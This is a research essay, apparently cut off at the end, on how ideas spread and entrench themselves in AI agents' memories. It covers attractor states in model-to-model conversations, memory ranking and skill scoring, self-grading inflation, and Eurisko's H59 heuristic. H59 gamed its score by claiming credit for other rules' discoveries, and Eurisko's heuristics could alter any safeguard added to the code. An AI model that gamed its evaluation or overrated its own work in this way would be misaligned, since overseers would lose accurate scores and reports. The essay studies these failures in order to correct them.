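A slight inclination can also become strong. If each session adopts the more probable hypothesis rather than picking at random, the share of sessions that blame the cache settles at about 95%. Griffiths and Kalish's formula gives this figure for any prior between 50% and 95%.

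Combining their chain with Henrich and Boyd's model shows that whether selection or attraction decides the outcome depends on how often rebuilding turns one idea into the other. In Henrich and Boyd's model, a 5% advantage in being passed on is enough for one idea to replace the other completely. If sessions that blame the network had that advantage in the sampling chain, and nothing else changed, the network's share would rise only from 40% to about 41%. Attraction would still decide the outcome, because so many sessions switch from one explanation to the other at each step. If only one session in a thousand switched in either direction, selection would decide it, and the same advantage would give the network a share of about 98%.

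### People and language models in chains

People in experiments behave much as the theory predicts. *Iterated Learning* (2007) reports an experiment in which people in chains learned how one quantity depended on another, each from the previous person's answers. According to *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution* (2026), the answers in these chains came to form a rising straight line within one to four generations, whatever relationship the chains started with.

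Chains do much better when each learner can test what it hears. *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood* (2026) describes an earlier study in which chains of eight people took turns playing an unfamiliar video game. Each person had two lives and left a message for the next player. These chains improved about as well as single players with unlimited lives. Players could discover that a message was misleading by playing the game. An agent that runs real tests can correct its ideas in the same way, but one that only summarises its own summaries is closer to the learners in Griffiths and Kalish's chain.

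*Eliciting the Priors of Large Language Models using Iterated In-Context Learning* (2024) also ran such chains, 100 of them, with GPT-4 on questions such as how long men live. Each answer shaped the next question while the model's weights stayed fixed, so the set-up resembled an agent reading its own notes. The study treats where the chains settle as the model's prior. This is justified only if the model samples its answers from its posterior, and *Do Language Models Have Bayesian Brains?* (2025) gives a method for testing whether a model does this or chooses deterministically.

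Attraction requires different starting points to end up in the same place. *LLM as a Broken Telephone* (2025) found that information becomes distorted when models repeatedly translate documents through several languages and back. Errors that scatter in all directions would also distort information, so distortion alone is not evidence of attraction.

### "Spiritual bliss"

In May 2025 Anthropic reported an example of such convergence. Its researchers connected two copies of Claude Opus 4 and gave them open-ended instructions such as "You have complete freedom". In 90–100% of the conversations, the copies soon began discussing consciousness and the nature of their own existence. They then thanked each other profusely, and by the thirtieth turn most conversations had reached themes of cosmic unity, often with Sanskrit words, emoji or blank messages to represent silence. In 200 conversations,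 the word "consciousness" appeared about 96 times per transcript on average. Anthropic had not trained the model to behave this way, and called the pattern a "spiritual bliss" attractor.

The conversations couldn't copy from one another, so copying between them can't explain why they ended alike. But within a conversation, each copy of the model reads everything said so far. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (Ko and Geiping, 2026) mentions a proposed explanation in which each copy returns a slightly stronger version of the other's warmth, and this builds up over many turns. If that is correct, the model's inclinations set the direction and a feedback loop within the conversation amplifies them. Anthropic's results fit this account. When the researchers let the copies end the conversation at any point, the copies stopped after about seven turns. By then they had discussed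 consciousness and expressed gratitude, but they had not reached the mystical stage.

When a model has no task, the pattern has no better idea to displace. However, Anthropic also saw the pattern in automated safety tests that gave the model a task or role, where about 13% of interactions reached it within 50 turns. In one of these interactions, the model began by planning a criminal network and ended with Buddhist phrases. The pattern displaced the model's task, though in this case the task was harmful.

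When Anthropic repeated the experiment across its models in April 2026, the endings differed by model. The blissful ending appeared in 32% of conversations between copies of Opus 4.1 and in none from the Claude 4.5 generation onwards. Opus 4.6 most often ended by exchanging single emoji. In 55% of its conversations, the newer Claude Mythos Preview repeatedly discussed being unable to finish. Every model received the same instructions, so the differences must come from the models.

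Lopez-Sola, Chandaria and Laukkonen (2026), in *Worldviews in Large Language Models*, got a different result for one of these models. They held five 60-message conversations with each of seven models. Four reached the bliss pattern, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and one model each from Google, DeepSeek and Alibaba. The results may differ because the two groups defined the pattern differently. Anthropic classified how conversations ended, and describes the blissful ending as long runs of capitalised affirmations, infinity symbols and celebratory emoji. Lopez-Sola and colleagues had a model assign stretches of conversation to phases, and counted a phase of "spiritual/meditative convergence" as bliss. The two groups also used different opening instructions.

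Lopez-Sola and colleagues suggest that the attractor comes from the dynamics of dialogue rather than the character of a particular model. Three models, including Claude Haiku 4.5, stayed out of it, which counts against this explanation. Models from different companies also learn from much of the same text, so they could easily share an inclination toward it.

Ko and Geiping looked for end states beyond this one pattern. They had copies of the same model debate 20 controversial topics for 20 turns, converted each reply into a list of numbers that represents its content and style, and subtracted the average for the topic. All the models' conversations began in the same region, but each model's then moved toward a region of their own. Repeated runs returned to similar regions, and so did conversations in which the copies had no side to argue. The paths and repeated runs are better evidence than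 the numerical score Ko and Geiping use for how separate the regions are. They treat any score above 1 as a sign of separation, but by their formula two identical clouds of points would score 2, and half of the models scored less than that. The results also concern habits of conversation, such as commenting on the discussion itself, more than beliefs that could be true or false.

### How to tell selection from attraction

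If an agent records which earlier notes each new note came from, a researcher can directly calculate both terms of the Price equation, selection and transformation. Suppose the share of notes with the instruction "always rebuild the cache" rises from 20% to 40%. The rise is due to selection if the additional notes descend from notes that already had this instruction, and to transformation if they descend from notes with the instruction "rebuild the cache when a file has changed" and the model dropped the condition while rewriting.

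Such records won't show whether the model would have thought of the rule anyway. To test this, the researcher can delete every note and log that mentions the rule, then give the agent the same kind of work. If attraction sustains the rule, it should become about as common as before, even when the agent starts from many different collections of notes. If the rule depends on copying, it should stay rare, because no copies remain, unless a later session happens to invent it again.

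The researcher can also hand the notes to a different model. If a rule then disappears, the old model's inclinations were probably sustaining it. A rule's survival is less informative, because the two models may share the inclination. Ko and Geiping did something similar by pairing different models in debate, and found that each drew the other towards its own end region, some much more strongly than others.

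The most direct test for selection is to change how often the software loads the rule while keeping the model and the wording of the notes fixed. Suppose a researcher makes the rule load 5% more often and waits for its share to settle. If the share rises from 40% to 41%, the model is creating the rule or its rival from scratch in most sessions. If the share climbs towards 98%, small differences in reuse are enough to determine which rule dominates.

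## How could an idea win re-use inside one AI without earning it?

The race between the two rules gave the cache rule an unexplained propagation advantage of 0.05. In a real agent, such an advantage could come from the software that ranks and scores memories, or from errors the agent makes when it treats its own records as evidence.

### Retrieval that refreshes a memory

An agent may have thousands of stored memories and room in its context for only a few, so its software has to rank them. *Generative Agents* (2023) did this for the inhabitants of a simulated town, whose behaviour came from a language model. The ranking adds three scores: how relevant a memory is to the current situation, how important the model judged it to be when storing it, and how recently the software retrieved it. The recency score shrinks by half a percent for every hour of game time:

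recency = 0.995^(hours since last retrieval)

A memory that has gone unused for a week (168 hours) scores 0.43, and one used an hour ago scores 0.995. Before adding the three scores, the software rescales each so that the lowest becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1. If these two memories are the extremes, rescaling widens the gap between them from 0.56 to 1, the same as the gap between the most and least relevant memories.

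Retrieving a memory resets its age, whether or not the memory helped. If two notes are equally relevant and important, and the context has room for only one, the agent will again retrieve the one it used most recently, while the other keeps ageing.

ACT-R, a theory of human cognition developed by the psychologist John Anderson, has a similar quantity that counts every past use as well as the latest:

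activation = ln(t₁^−0.5 + t₂^−0.5 + …)

Each *t* is the time since one of the uses. Suppose an agent used a note once a day for thirty days and then left it alone for a week. With *t* in hours, the sum inside the brackets is about 1.43. A note used only once, an hour ago, has a sum of 1, so the first note ranks higher. The formula in *Generative Agents* would rank the first note far lower, at 0.43 against 0.995. An idea with a long history of use would therefore be harder to displace from a memory that worked like ACT-R.

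Anderson counted past uses because people tend to need again what they have needed often and recently. That makes sense when events in the world determine what a person has to remember. But if the ranking determines which ideas the agent uses, an idea's past use partly reflects how highly it was ranked before.

Some current systems still favour memories that have been used before. In *SuperLocalMemory V3.3* (2026), the strength of a memory includes a term proportional to log(1 + number of accesses), and stronger memories fade more slowly. If that were the only term, a memory with twenty accesses would take more than four times as long to fade as a memory with one. *CAMeR* (2026) reports a 20-round test in which memories on topics that came up kept weights between 0.92 and 1.0, while memories on a topic that never came up decayed to 0.818. In a 100-round test with a larger set of overlapping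 topics, the gap was only 0.039. *Retrieval-Driven Memory Reconsolidation for Long-Term LLM Agents* (2026) gives retrieval a larger role by reorganising the links among related memories each time the agent retrieves them.

*Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents* (Lam, Li and colleagues, 2026) proposes a framework designed to keep memories accurate. It would remove memories that have decayed too far, but it times the decay from the last successful retrieval. A stale fact that the agent keeps retrieving would therefore look fresh, and the framework's separate consistency checks would have to catch it.

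The simplest fix is to measure the decay from the last time something confirmed the memory. *Hierarchical Memory for High-Efficiency Long-Term Reasoning in LLM Agents* (2025) comes close to this. A memory gains weight if the user approves of the answer it helped to produce, loses weight if the user disputes the answer, and fades as usual if the user gives no feedback, even though it was retrieved. But users approve of whole answers and may not know which memories contributed to them.

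### Scores that reward use

Many agents also score their stored skills so that they can delete the worst. Qiu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *AutoRefine*, describe a system that does this at intervals, removing the lowest-scoring fifth. Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026), in *More Memory, Worse Agents*, tested a version of it with a simpler score:

score = (successes ÷ uses) × ln(1 + uses)

A "use" here means the software included the skill in the model's prompt, and a "success" means the agent then completed the task.

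| Record | Success rate | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 3 successes in 3 uses | 100% | 1.39 |
| 6 in 10 | 60% | 1.44 |
| 250 in 1,000 | 25% | 1.73 |
| 40 in 100 | 40% | 1.85 |

The skill that has never failed has the lowest score. It can also now be deleted, because this version of AutoRefine protects only skills with fewer than three uses.

Three successes in a row may be luck, so it is reasonable to be wary of a short record. Wang and colleagues explain the logarithm as a way to discount skills with only one or two uses. But the logarithm keeps growing long after a record is long enough to trust. At the same success rate, a skill with 1,000 uses scores about 50% more than one with 100. A simple alternative is to add one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to every record before calculating the success rate. The four skills in the table would then score 80%, 58%, 25% and 40%, and the imaginary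 results would matter less as real ones accumulated.

A skill that helps a little on many tasks may be worth more than one that helps a lot on a few, but this doesn't justify the logarithm, because the formula doesn't measure how much a skill helps. If the agent would complete 45% of the tasks with no skill, the skill with 40 successes in 100 is making it worse, and using that skill more would do more damage while raising its score.

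In the original AutoRefine, the logarithm's stated purpose is to encourage use without letting any one skill dominate. The original score also has a third factor, which favours skills that the agent applies when the software offers them. When AutoRefine merges two similar skills, it adds their counts. Suppose two near-copies of the cache rule each have 20 successes in 50 uses. By the simpler formula, each scores 1.57 and the merged rule scores 1.85, although the rule has not improved. If both copies were used on the same 50 tasks, the merged record also counts each task twice. *MEMOIR* (Anand, Raj and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by giving a merged memory the larger of the two counts instead of their sum.

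In the version that Wang and colleagues tested, the score only determines which skills are kept. The software retrieves skills by their similarity to the task, so a much-used skill benefits by staying available while others are removed. The feedback would be stronger if the same score determined retrieval, because each use would make the next one more likely. Codex comes closer to this, because it ranks its memories first by how often it has used them.

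### Credit for being present

A skill's success rate is only as reliable as the rule for crediting skills with successes. The tested version of AutoRefine puts up to five skills in the prompt and credits all of them with a success when the agent completes the task.

Suppose the coding agent has a skill for checking file names, which raises its success rate on a common kind of task from 50% to 80%. The software always retrieves the cache rule along with this skill, because both mention failing tests. The cache rule contributes nothing, but its recorded success rate is also 80%. A third skill applies to much harder tasks, where it raises the success rate from 10% to 40%. After the same number of uses, the cache rule will have twice the score of the third skill.

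Qiu and colleagues have a separate AI agent check whether the main agent applied a skill that the software retrieved, so a skill gets no credit just for being in the prompt. The check wouldn't catch the cache rule, because the agent does rebuild the cache.

After the agent answers a question, MEMOIR raises each retrieved memory's importance score in proportion to the share of the memory's words that also appear in the answer. The increase is smaller for memories lower in the search results, even when the overlap is the same. Suppose an answer contains all five words of the note "rebuild the cache before testing" and ten words of a forty-word note that supplied the correct file name. The overlaps are 100% and 25%, so from the same search position, the short note's score rises four times as much.

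Importance scores in MEMOIR never fall. Anand and colleagues chose this because a memory can lie dormant for many sessions and then become essential. When they let scores decay or go down, the system found 4.6 to 5.9 percentage points less of the evidence needed for questions that combine several memories. They also report that the credit scheme as a whole raised the share of relevant evidence among the top five results by 1.5 points. A crude measure of credit can improve retrieval on average and still favour the wrong memory in particular cases.

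A more direct method, which MEMOIR includes as an option, is to remove one memory and measure how much the answer changes. The change could be for better or worse, so the agent also needs the right answer to compare against. Duplicates can also mislead this test. If the prompt holds two copies of the same good rule, removing only one changes nothing, so neither copy gets credit.

An agent could test the cache rule by skipping the rebuild at random. It could test any other memory by randomly leaving it out along with all its near-copies. But the agent would then sometimes do a task without a memory that would have helped.

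### Conclusions that come back as evidence

An agent can also mistake its own earlier conclusion for new information. Bayes' rule shows how much difference this makes. It is easiest to apply to odds, which are the chance that a claim is true divided by the chance that it is false:

new odds = old odds × strength of the evidence

Suppose the coding agent gives a 10% chance, or odds of 1 to 9, to the claim that a faulty cache is behind a series of failures. It then finds an unusual time stamp, which is twice as likely if the claim is true as if it is false. The odds become 2 to 9, or 18%, and the agent writes a note that the cache is a likely cause. In a later session, it reads the note and mistakes it for separate evidence. If this repeats until the agent has counted the time stamp five times, its belief rises from 10% to 18%, 31%, 47%, 64% and finally 78%, even though it has only read and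 written notes since the first step.

This is an error about where a belief came from, so a record of sources can prevent it. The system in the 2023 paper *Generative Agents* kept such a record. Two or three times a day, the model reviewed its recent memories and wrote more general "reflections", citing the memories behind each one. One reflection, that a character called Klaus Mueller "is dedicated to his research on gentrification", cited four numbered statements as evidence. The second statement, that he enjoyed reading a book on gentrification, was itself an earlier reflection. Following the citations back could show whether the four statements rested on four separate observations or partly on the same one.

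The citations only help if the agent or its software follows them. An agent that reads the reflection as plain text will see four reasons. If the software has deleted the old transcripts, the agent may be unable to follow the citations at all. Lam and colleagues warn that repeated summarising can also gradually distort facts. If one summary changes "may be the cache" to "is the cache", the next session will start with a certainty that the evidence didn't support.

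A stored score can lose its source in the same way. In *Memory Reward Inflation in Self-Improving LLM Agents*, Asadolahi, Amini and colleagues (2026) studied agents that grade their own past answers and store each answer with its grade. In a later session, the agent sees a high grade but can't tell whether it came from a real test or from its own opinion of its work. They found that agents tended to overrate wrong answers, and the most overrated ones then had the most influence on later work.

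Invented numbers can illustrate the paper's formula for the effect on retrieval. Suppose a store contains 90 correct memories, each with a score of 1, and 10 wrong ones, and the chance of retrieving a memory is proportional to e^(2 × score). If the agent accurately scores the wrong memories at 0, they account for 1.5% of retrievals. If it gives them 0.8, they account for 6.9%. Even when retrieval ignores the scores, a high score can give a wrong memory more influence because the agent sees the score and trusts the memory more.

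Asadolahi and colleagues found in experiments that asking another model to check the grades did not reliably solve the problem, even when that model was more capable or came from a different family. More capable checkers were more accurate overall but still tended to make the same mistakes. The team also proved that, in its mathematical model, a checker can correct the inflation only if its errors are sufficiently independent of the agent's. Running a program's tests is more likely to meet this condition than asking another model.

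They also developed a correction that needs no answer key, and tested it on BIRD, a set of tasks in which the agent turns questions into database queries. An agent without memory got 52.4% right, one with self-graded memory got 54.0%, and one with corrected grades got 56.9%. Memory with inflated grades still helped, but the agent gained less from its experience than it could have.

### Beliefs that avoid being tested

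An agent that trusts only real results can still go wrong if its beliefs determine which results it sees. Denrell and March (2001), in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, call one case of this the "hot stove effect", after Mark Twain's remark about a cat that sits on a hot stove and afterwards won't sit on a cold one either.

A learner that repeats what has worked and avoids what hasn't will correct its overestimates, because it keeps trying those options, but not its underestimates, because it stops trying them. For example, an agent might try a remedy that works half the time, and try it again only if the first attempt succeeded. Half of all such agents see a failure and estimate the success rate at 0%. The other half see a success and then have an even chance of another, so their estimates average 75%. The average estimate across all agents is therefore 37.5%, below the true rate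 of 50%, even though no agent misread a result.

Denrell proves in *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs* that the bias remains even if a learner samples a disappointing option less often instead of abandoning it. If the agents try the remedy once more after a failure and four more times after a success, their average estimate is 42.5%, still below the true 50%. Denrell also shows that most learners who follow Bayes' rule underestimate an option in this setting, so better reasoning about the results is not enough to remove the bias.

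All this benefits the rule against the option. *Learn2Play Bench* (Li, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from a game in which players combine ingredients to make gems. After one combination failed, an agent running on Claude Opus 5 added to its own instructions a rule against many other combinations, including one that would have worked. As long as the agent obeyed the rule, it could not discover that this combination worked. Obeying the instruction to "always" rebuild the cache likewise prevents an agent from testing that instruction.

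Li and colleagues suggest keeping the full history of play, so that the agent can recheck the evidence and revise its conclusions. Of the six memory methods they tested with the model Kimi K3, the one that kept full histories did best. But with Opus 5, the method that had produced the bad rule got the highest average score. A full history would at least show that the agent had tried only one combination, though not what the others would have done.

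A similar shortage of evidence can arise during a model's training. *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026) examined small language models on a puzzle whose best decision is known exactly. The models then went through reinforcement learning, which makes rewarded actions more likely. Whether this made a model stubborn depended on how often the right action succeeded before the training, and on how much of that success the model was exposed to during training.

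The usual remedy is to retry neglected options on purpose. When the agents of Wang and colleagues choose among four ways of using past records, each option gets a bonus that is larger if they have tried it less:

bonus = 0.5 × √(ln(attempts at similar tasks) ÷ attempts with this option)

Suppose that in ten attempts at similar tasks, one option was tried once and failed, and another was tried nine times and succeeded four times. Leaving aside adjustments for cost and recency, each option's score is its success rate plus a bonus. The failed option scores 0 + 0.76 = 0.76 and the other scores 0.44 + 0.25 = 0.69, so the system tries the failed option again. If the other option had succeeded seven times, it would have scored 1.03 and been chosen instead. The bonus can't grow indefinitely because the system uses at most ten past attempts, but one choice in ten is random, so any option can still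 be picked again.

Retrying has drawbacks. Denrell and March found that learning more slowly, or less precisely, reduces the bias against options that had a bad start, but also makes a learner more likely to persist with options that really are bad. An agent also shouldn't test some rules by breaking them. For example, an agent that avoids deleting a customer's database should not break that rule one time in ten to see whether it is still needed.

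### Beliefs that make themselves true

Sometimes the agent does test a belief, but the belief passes because the agent has acted on it. Abram Demski's story *The Parable of Predict-O-Matic* (2019) is about a machine that learns to make accurate forecasts. Its makers realise that people may act on the forecasts they hear. Training that rewards accuracy could therefore favour forecasts that come true because people act on them.

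The predictor doesn't need to intend this or understand how it works. *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies Aren’t Always About Self-Awareness*, a later post about the same machine, supposes that the machine knows itself only from the outside, as a device whose "predictions always seem to come true". It could then treat the fact that it will predict an event as a reason to expect that event. No one needs to hear the prediction, either. *Self Fulfilling/Refuting Prophecies*, a reference page on the LessWrong forum, includes beliefs that affect reality without being spoken, such as a person's belief that they are confident.

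A single agent can make its own belief come true through its work. Suppose a coding agent believes that a project's tests are unreliable and fail in about half of all runs. It stops investigating the failures, faults build up, and the tests do fail in half of all runs. Another agent on an identical project believes that the tests fail in one run out of ten. It treats each failure as a sign of a real fault and repairs it, so the rate stays at one in ten. Both agents can check their logs and find the failure rate they expected, so each keeps the belief it started with.

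The first agent's belief is true, so checking its accuracy won't remove it. But the agent does worse with the belief than without it. To find this out, the agent would have to act for a while as if it believed something else, for example by investigating every failure for a month and seeing whether the rate falls.

Developers can also train a forecasting system only on events that its forecasts couldn't have influenced, so that a forecast isn't rewarded for making itself come true. This works less well for an agent that plans its own actions, because the agent knows its own beliefs and can act on them.

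### Special content or a head start

A belief can make itself true only if it concerns something the agent's actions affect, which rules out a belief about the melting point of tin. A rule can escape testing only if it keeps the agent away from the cases that would show it to be wrong, as a ban or an instruction to do something every time does. An instruction to copy the idea would be another kind of special content, and it matters most when several agents exchange messages.

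Double counting, refreshed memories and scores that reward use would favour almost any idea that got an early lead. Crediting ideas for being in the prompt when a task succeeds would also favour such an idea, provided it kept appearing alongside better ones. Broad wording would earn an idea more of this credit, because a note that seems relevant to many tasks will be in the prompt for more of the successes.

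An idea may get an early lead just by appearing in the context, even in a record of its failure. *Feedback That Backfires* (2026) tested what small language models do after a tool call fails. Recording the failed command and its error message made all six models more likely to write the same command again. They repeated it word for word in 19% of cases, compared with 0% before the failure was recorded. Most of the effect came from having the command in the context, and the error message made little difference. Larger models may be less prone to this.

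How much a head start matters depends on how the agent chooses. Suppose two equally useful notes have been used once each, and the software picks between them with probability proportional to each note's past uses. In the long run, either note's share is equally likely to settle anywhere between 0 and 100%. If one note starts with ten uses and the other with one, the second has only about a one in a thousand chance of ending up with the larger share. Where one idea has a steady advantage, as in the race between the two rules, a head start for the other only delays the point at which the first takes the lead.

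The lead can become permanent when the choice also determines what the agent learns. *Learning and Self-Reinforcing Behavior* (Meyer and Zwiebel, 2007) models a decision-maker who gains more precise information each time they accept an opportunity and loses what has built up each time they reject one. Earlier decisions then affect later ones even though the decision-maker is trying to choose well. An agent that always picked the skill with the highest AutoRefine score would be in a similar position, choosing a skill with 40 successes in 100 uses over one with 6 in 10. As long as the first skill kept succeeding 40% of the time, its score would keep rising, and the agent would never try the second skill again, despite its higher success rate.

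## Did early AI programs produce self-propagating rules?

The clearest reported case of a self-propagating rule inside a single AI comes from Eurisko, a program that Douglas Lenat developed at Stanford University from 1976 into the early 1980s. It searched for new concepts in fields such as mathematics and circuit design, and wrote new rules of thumb, or heuristics, to guide its search. One of these rules reached nearly the highest possible score by adding its name to other rules' discoveries.

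### How Eurisko scored its rules

Lenat's earlier program, AM, explored mathematics using heuristics he had written. The journalist George Johnson reports in *Eurisko, the Computer with a Mind of its Own* (1984) that the share of AM's new concepts that were any good fell from 62.5% to less than 10% as it moved from sets to numbers, because its heuristics dealt with sets. Lenat concluded that a discovery program would have to improve its heuristics as it ran.

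Lenat's *EURISKO* (1983) describes how Eurisko stored every concept as a record with named slots. Heuristics were records too, with slots for when they applied and what they did, so Eurisko could alter them the same way it altered mathematical concepts. A slot called Worth rated how useful the record had been, from 0 to 1000. Very general methods had fairly low Worth because they had seldom produced a useful result. When several heuristics applied to a task, Eurisko chose the one with the highest Worth, other things being equal.

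Lenat (1981) includes a log of a March 1981 run in which the heuristic H1's own code attached a tag crediting H1 when it proposed a task. The code also set the task's priority by averaging H1's Worth with that of the concept in question. For a task about a concept worth 500, a heuristic written this way would set a priority of about 750 if its own Worth were 999, but only 500 if its Worth were 500. A higher Worth therefore gave a heuristic more influence over what the program did next.

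The log also shows Eurisko making variants of H1 after finding that over four-fifths of H1's results were "trash". It picked slots at random and changed something in each. In one variant, it replaced the name H1 with H1-2 in the code that calculated the Worth of new conjectures. Random edits could therefore change the parts of a heuristic that assigned value, and Eurisko had no way to tell whether an edit had improved the heuristic's work or only the way it assigned value.

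### Heuristic H59

One of the first heuristics that Eurisko wrote, H59, quickly reached a Worth of 999. Lenat was excited, but when he examined it he couldn't see what it was doing so well. He monitored it and found that whenever Eurisko made a conjecture of high Worth, H59 added its own name to the list of discoverers.

Eurisko's scores were meant to reward results, unlike the present-day scores that reward use alone. But Eurisko credited each result to the heuristic recorded as its creator, and any heuristic could change that record. H59 scored well by putting its own name on valuable conjectures, so its score depended on how many of them the other heuristics produced.

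Lenat found it hard to prevent this kind of cheating because the heuristics had full access to Eurisko's code and could alter any safeguard he added. He eventually set aside a small "meta-level" of code that the rest of the program couldn't change. A safeguard placed there would stay intact, but it would still have to assign credit correctly. In a simple version, the protected code would record which heuristic was running when each conjecture appeared and ignore any names the heuristics wrote.

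H59 fits the definition of a self-propagating idea, even though it did not copy itself. Its action raised its own score, which Eurisko used to choose among heuristics, and the action had no other use. The evidence is limited because Lenat reports H59's score but not how often it ran or what the program lost by running it. He also reviewed Eurisko's output about every 12 hours of running time, removing heuristics he thought bad and rewarding those he liked, so nobody knows how far H59 would have crowded out better heuristics if he had left it alone.

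*Beyond Fixed Representations* (2026) describes "some" of Eurisko's heuristics as parasites that captured the standard by which the program scored them. Lenat's paper gives details of only one, though he writes of a "generic type" of cheating. Johnson's article tells much the same story, except that the heuristic searched the pool of new concepts for those with the highest Worth and then put its name on them. Johnson had interviewed Lenat, so this is probably not independent evidence. He adds that "mutant" heuristics sometimes did little except trigger themselves again, which trapped the program in an endless loop. This is the simplest form of re-use, but it is easy to spot, and Eurisko kept records of normal running times partly to detect such loops.

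### Rules that Eurisko removed by itself

Eurisko did delete some bad heuristics without Lenat's help. In one case it tried to generalise a successful heuristic, H12, by changing an "and" to an "or" in the quick test that decided whether H12 might be relevant. The new version passed this test much more often but then failed the fuller test that followed, so it was relevant no more often than before. Eurisko detected this, deleted the new version and wrote several heuristics that would have prevented the mistake. It treated most of these as likely to be too sweeping, so it gave each only some chance of being followed and recorded how well each worked. It eventually kept two, one of which prohibited that particular change.

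Like H59, the altered H12 gained extra consideration without being more useful. Eurisko detected this because it recorded both how often a heuristic seemed relevant and how often it was relevant. It had no second record against which to check the discoveries credited to H59.

Another heuristic, also written by Eurisko, called for deleting all machine-written heuristics on the grounds that they were terrible. That included itself, and Eurisko happened to delete it early. If it had been last in the queue, all the others would have been deleted first. An idea can harm its own survival as well as help it, and here the outcome depended on the order in which the program worked.

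Unlike Eurisko, a language model can read a heuristic and understand what it is for, so a note telling it to "list this note as a source of every good result" would probably look suspicious. But something has to prompt the model to inspect the note. Lenat inspected H59 because its score was surprisingly high. A reasoner that inspects only its low-scoring rules, which is the natural way to look for ones to delete, would miss a rule like H59.

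### Can anyone check the story?

For forty years, outsiders had to rely largely on Lenat's descriptions. Ritchie and Hanna (1984) used AM as an example of an impressive program whose techniques were "somewhat obscure". The computer scientist Tom Dietterich called AM a methodological failure because nobody had run follow-up studies to find out why it succeeded and failed. These complaints apply at least as strongly to Eurisko, whose code Lenat kept private.

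*Discovery Systems* (Haase, 1987) describes an attempt at MIT to rebuild parts of both programs almost directly from Lenat's accounts. Haase went on to write his own discovery program and found the earlier work sound enough to build on. However, his paper deals with how such programs form concepts and does not reproduce H59.

The original code turned up in November 2023. In *Doug Lenat's source code for AM and EURISKO*, White_Flame describes searching for file names from Lenat's thesis and finding Lenat's old Stanford files in a public archive. A password had protected them until Lenat's death that year. A programmer called seveno4 has since published a version, *EURISKO*, that runs on a modern revival of the Lisp system Lenat used. White_Flame reports that it needed "almost no changes".

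This confirms that Eurisko existed as a working program, but running it may not reproduce H59, because Eurisko chose many of its edits at random. A researcher could instead write H59 by hand from Lenat's description, add it to a version of the program without the protected code, and measure how its score and use change. Blocking only H59's ability to add its name to discoveries would then show how much of its success came from doing so.

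### Shortcuts that cost more than they save

A rule can also be reused often without promoting itself. In the 1980s, several research groups built programs that solved problems by searching through possible steps and then stored shortcuts for later use. The shortcuts were correct, but the programs sometimes became slower as they learned more. Researchers called this the utility problem.

Steven Minton analysed it in *Quantitative Results Concerning the Utility of Explanation-Based Learning* (1990), using a planning program called PRODIGY. After solving a problem, PRODIGY worked out why a choice had succeeded or failed and stored the reason as a rule for future choices. From then on it had to check whether the rule applied, a step called matching, and this took time even when the answer was no. Minton's formula for the value of a rule is:

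utility = (average saving × frequency of application) − average matching cost

The saving is the time the rule saves when it applies, and the frequency is the share of checks in which it applies. Suppose a rule saves 2 seconds whenever it applies, applies in 2% of checks, and takes 0.1 seconds to check. Its utility is 2 × 0.02 − 0.1 = −0.06 seconds, which means each check slows the program by an average of 0.06 seconds. With 500 such rules, a decision takes an average of 30 seconds longer than with none. If a faster matching method cut the time per check to 0.01 seconds, the rule would save an average of 0.03 seconds per check.

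PRODIGY kept statistics on its rules and discarded any whose estimated utility was negative. Without a step like this, a program keeps trying a useless rule because it tries every rule it has stored. The rule doesn't cause this, so it isn't self-propagating, although the program reuses it more than its value justifies.

In *The Role of Forgetting in Learning* (1988), Shaul Markovitch and Paul Scott described experiments with a program that learned to find its way through a space of possible states. Most of what it learned had negative value even though it was correct, and deleting some of this knowledge at random could make the program much faster. Random deletion didn't help in the earlier race between two rules, but it helps here because checking each stored rule slows the whole search.

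A reasoner could understand its own rules and still have this problem. If it examined one of these shortcuts, it would find a true statement that sometimes saves time. It would discover the harm only by measuring how often the rule applies and how much time it spends checking the rule. The coding agent has a similar problem when its notes fill the context with correct advice about rare faults, leaving less room for the task.

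### Copiers without a score

H59 exploited a score. Two sets of experiments with artificial worlds, which had no score to exploit, show that self-copying can arise anyway.

In the early 1990s, the theoretical biologist Walter Fontana built what he called an algorithmic chemistry. Its "molecules" were small mathematical functions that could take another function as input and return a third. He and Leo Buss described the results in *The Arrival of the Fittest* (1994). A run began with about a thousand random functions. At each step, the computer picked two at random, applied one to the other and added the result, then removed a function at random to keep the total constant.

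Although nothing rewarded functions for what they did, populations often came to consist of a single function that copied itself, or a small group whose members copied one another. The simplest copier returns whatever it receives, so it returns itself when it receives itself.

Fontana and Buss then banned copying by discarding any result identical to one of the two functions that had produced it. The runs now produced larger networks of functions that kept making one another, instead of single functions that copied themselves. These networks persisted and could often rebuild members that the experimenters removed. Cole Mathis and colleagues repeated the work with far more computing power in *Self-Organization in Computation and Chemistry* (2024) and found complex stable networks more often than they had expected, though the networks did not easily combine into larger ones.

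In *Computational Life* (2024), Blaise Agüera y Arcas and colleagues used short computer programs instead of functions. Their main experiment began with 131,072 strings of 64 random bytes. Some byte values acted as instructions, and the rest did nothing. The computer repeatedly joined two strings end to end, ran the result as one program that could rewrite itself, and split it in two again. A string that copied itself over its partner would leave two copies of itself.

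In about 40% of runs, self-copying programs appeared and took over within 16,000 rounds. They also arose when the researchers switched off random mutation, so the programs' rewriting of themselves and one another supplied enough variation. But in a very simple language called SUBLEQ, copiers did not arise by chance, although one that the researchers wrote by hand could spread. The shortest copier in that language was much longer, so one was far less likely to form at random.

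These worlds are a poor model of a reasoner in one important respect, because the computer ran whatever it picked without judging it, whereas a note in an agent's memory has no effect until the model reads it and decides to act on it. The worlds also had no task at which a copier could do worse than its rivals. The experiments show that copying needs no reward, but not that copiers can displace useful ideas in a system that checks for usefulness.

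The networks that survived the ban on copying resemble beliefs more closely, because a reasoner often derives one belief from others. Suppose the coding agent believes that the cache is often out of date, that it should therefore rebuild the cache before every test, and that the tests pass because it does so. The last belief supports the first. If someone deletes any one of the three, the agent can derive it again from the other two. To remove the group, the agent would have to notice that the beliefs rest only on one another, and then run a test without rebuilding the cache.

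## What happens to mistaken ideas in the memories of AI agents?

An agent that can re-derive a deleted belief from its other beliefs may also be able to re-derive it from records of its own behaviour. Researchers have begun to study this by having agents work through hundreds of tasks and learn only from what they store.

### Agents that copy their own examples

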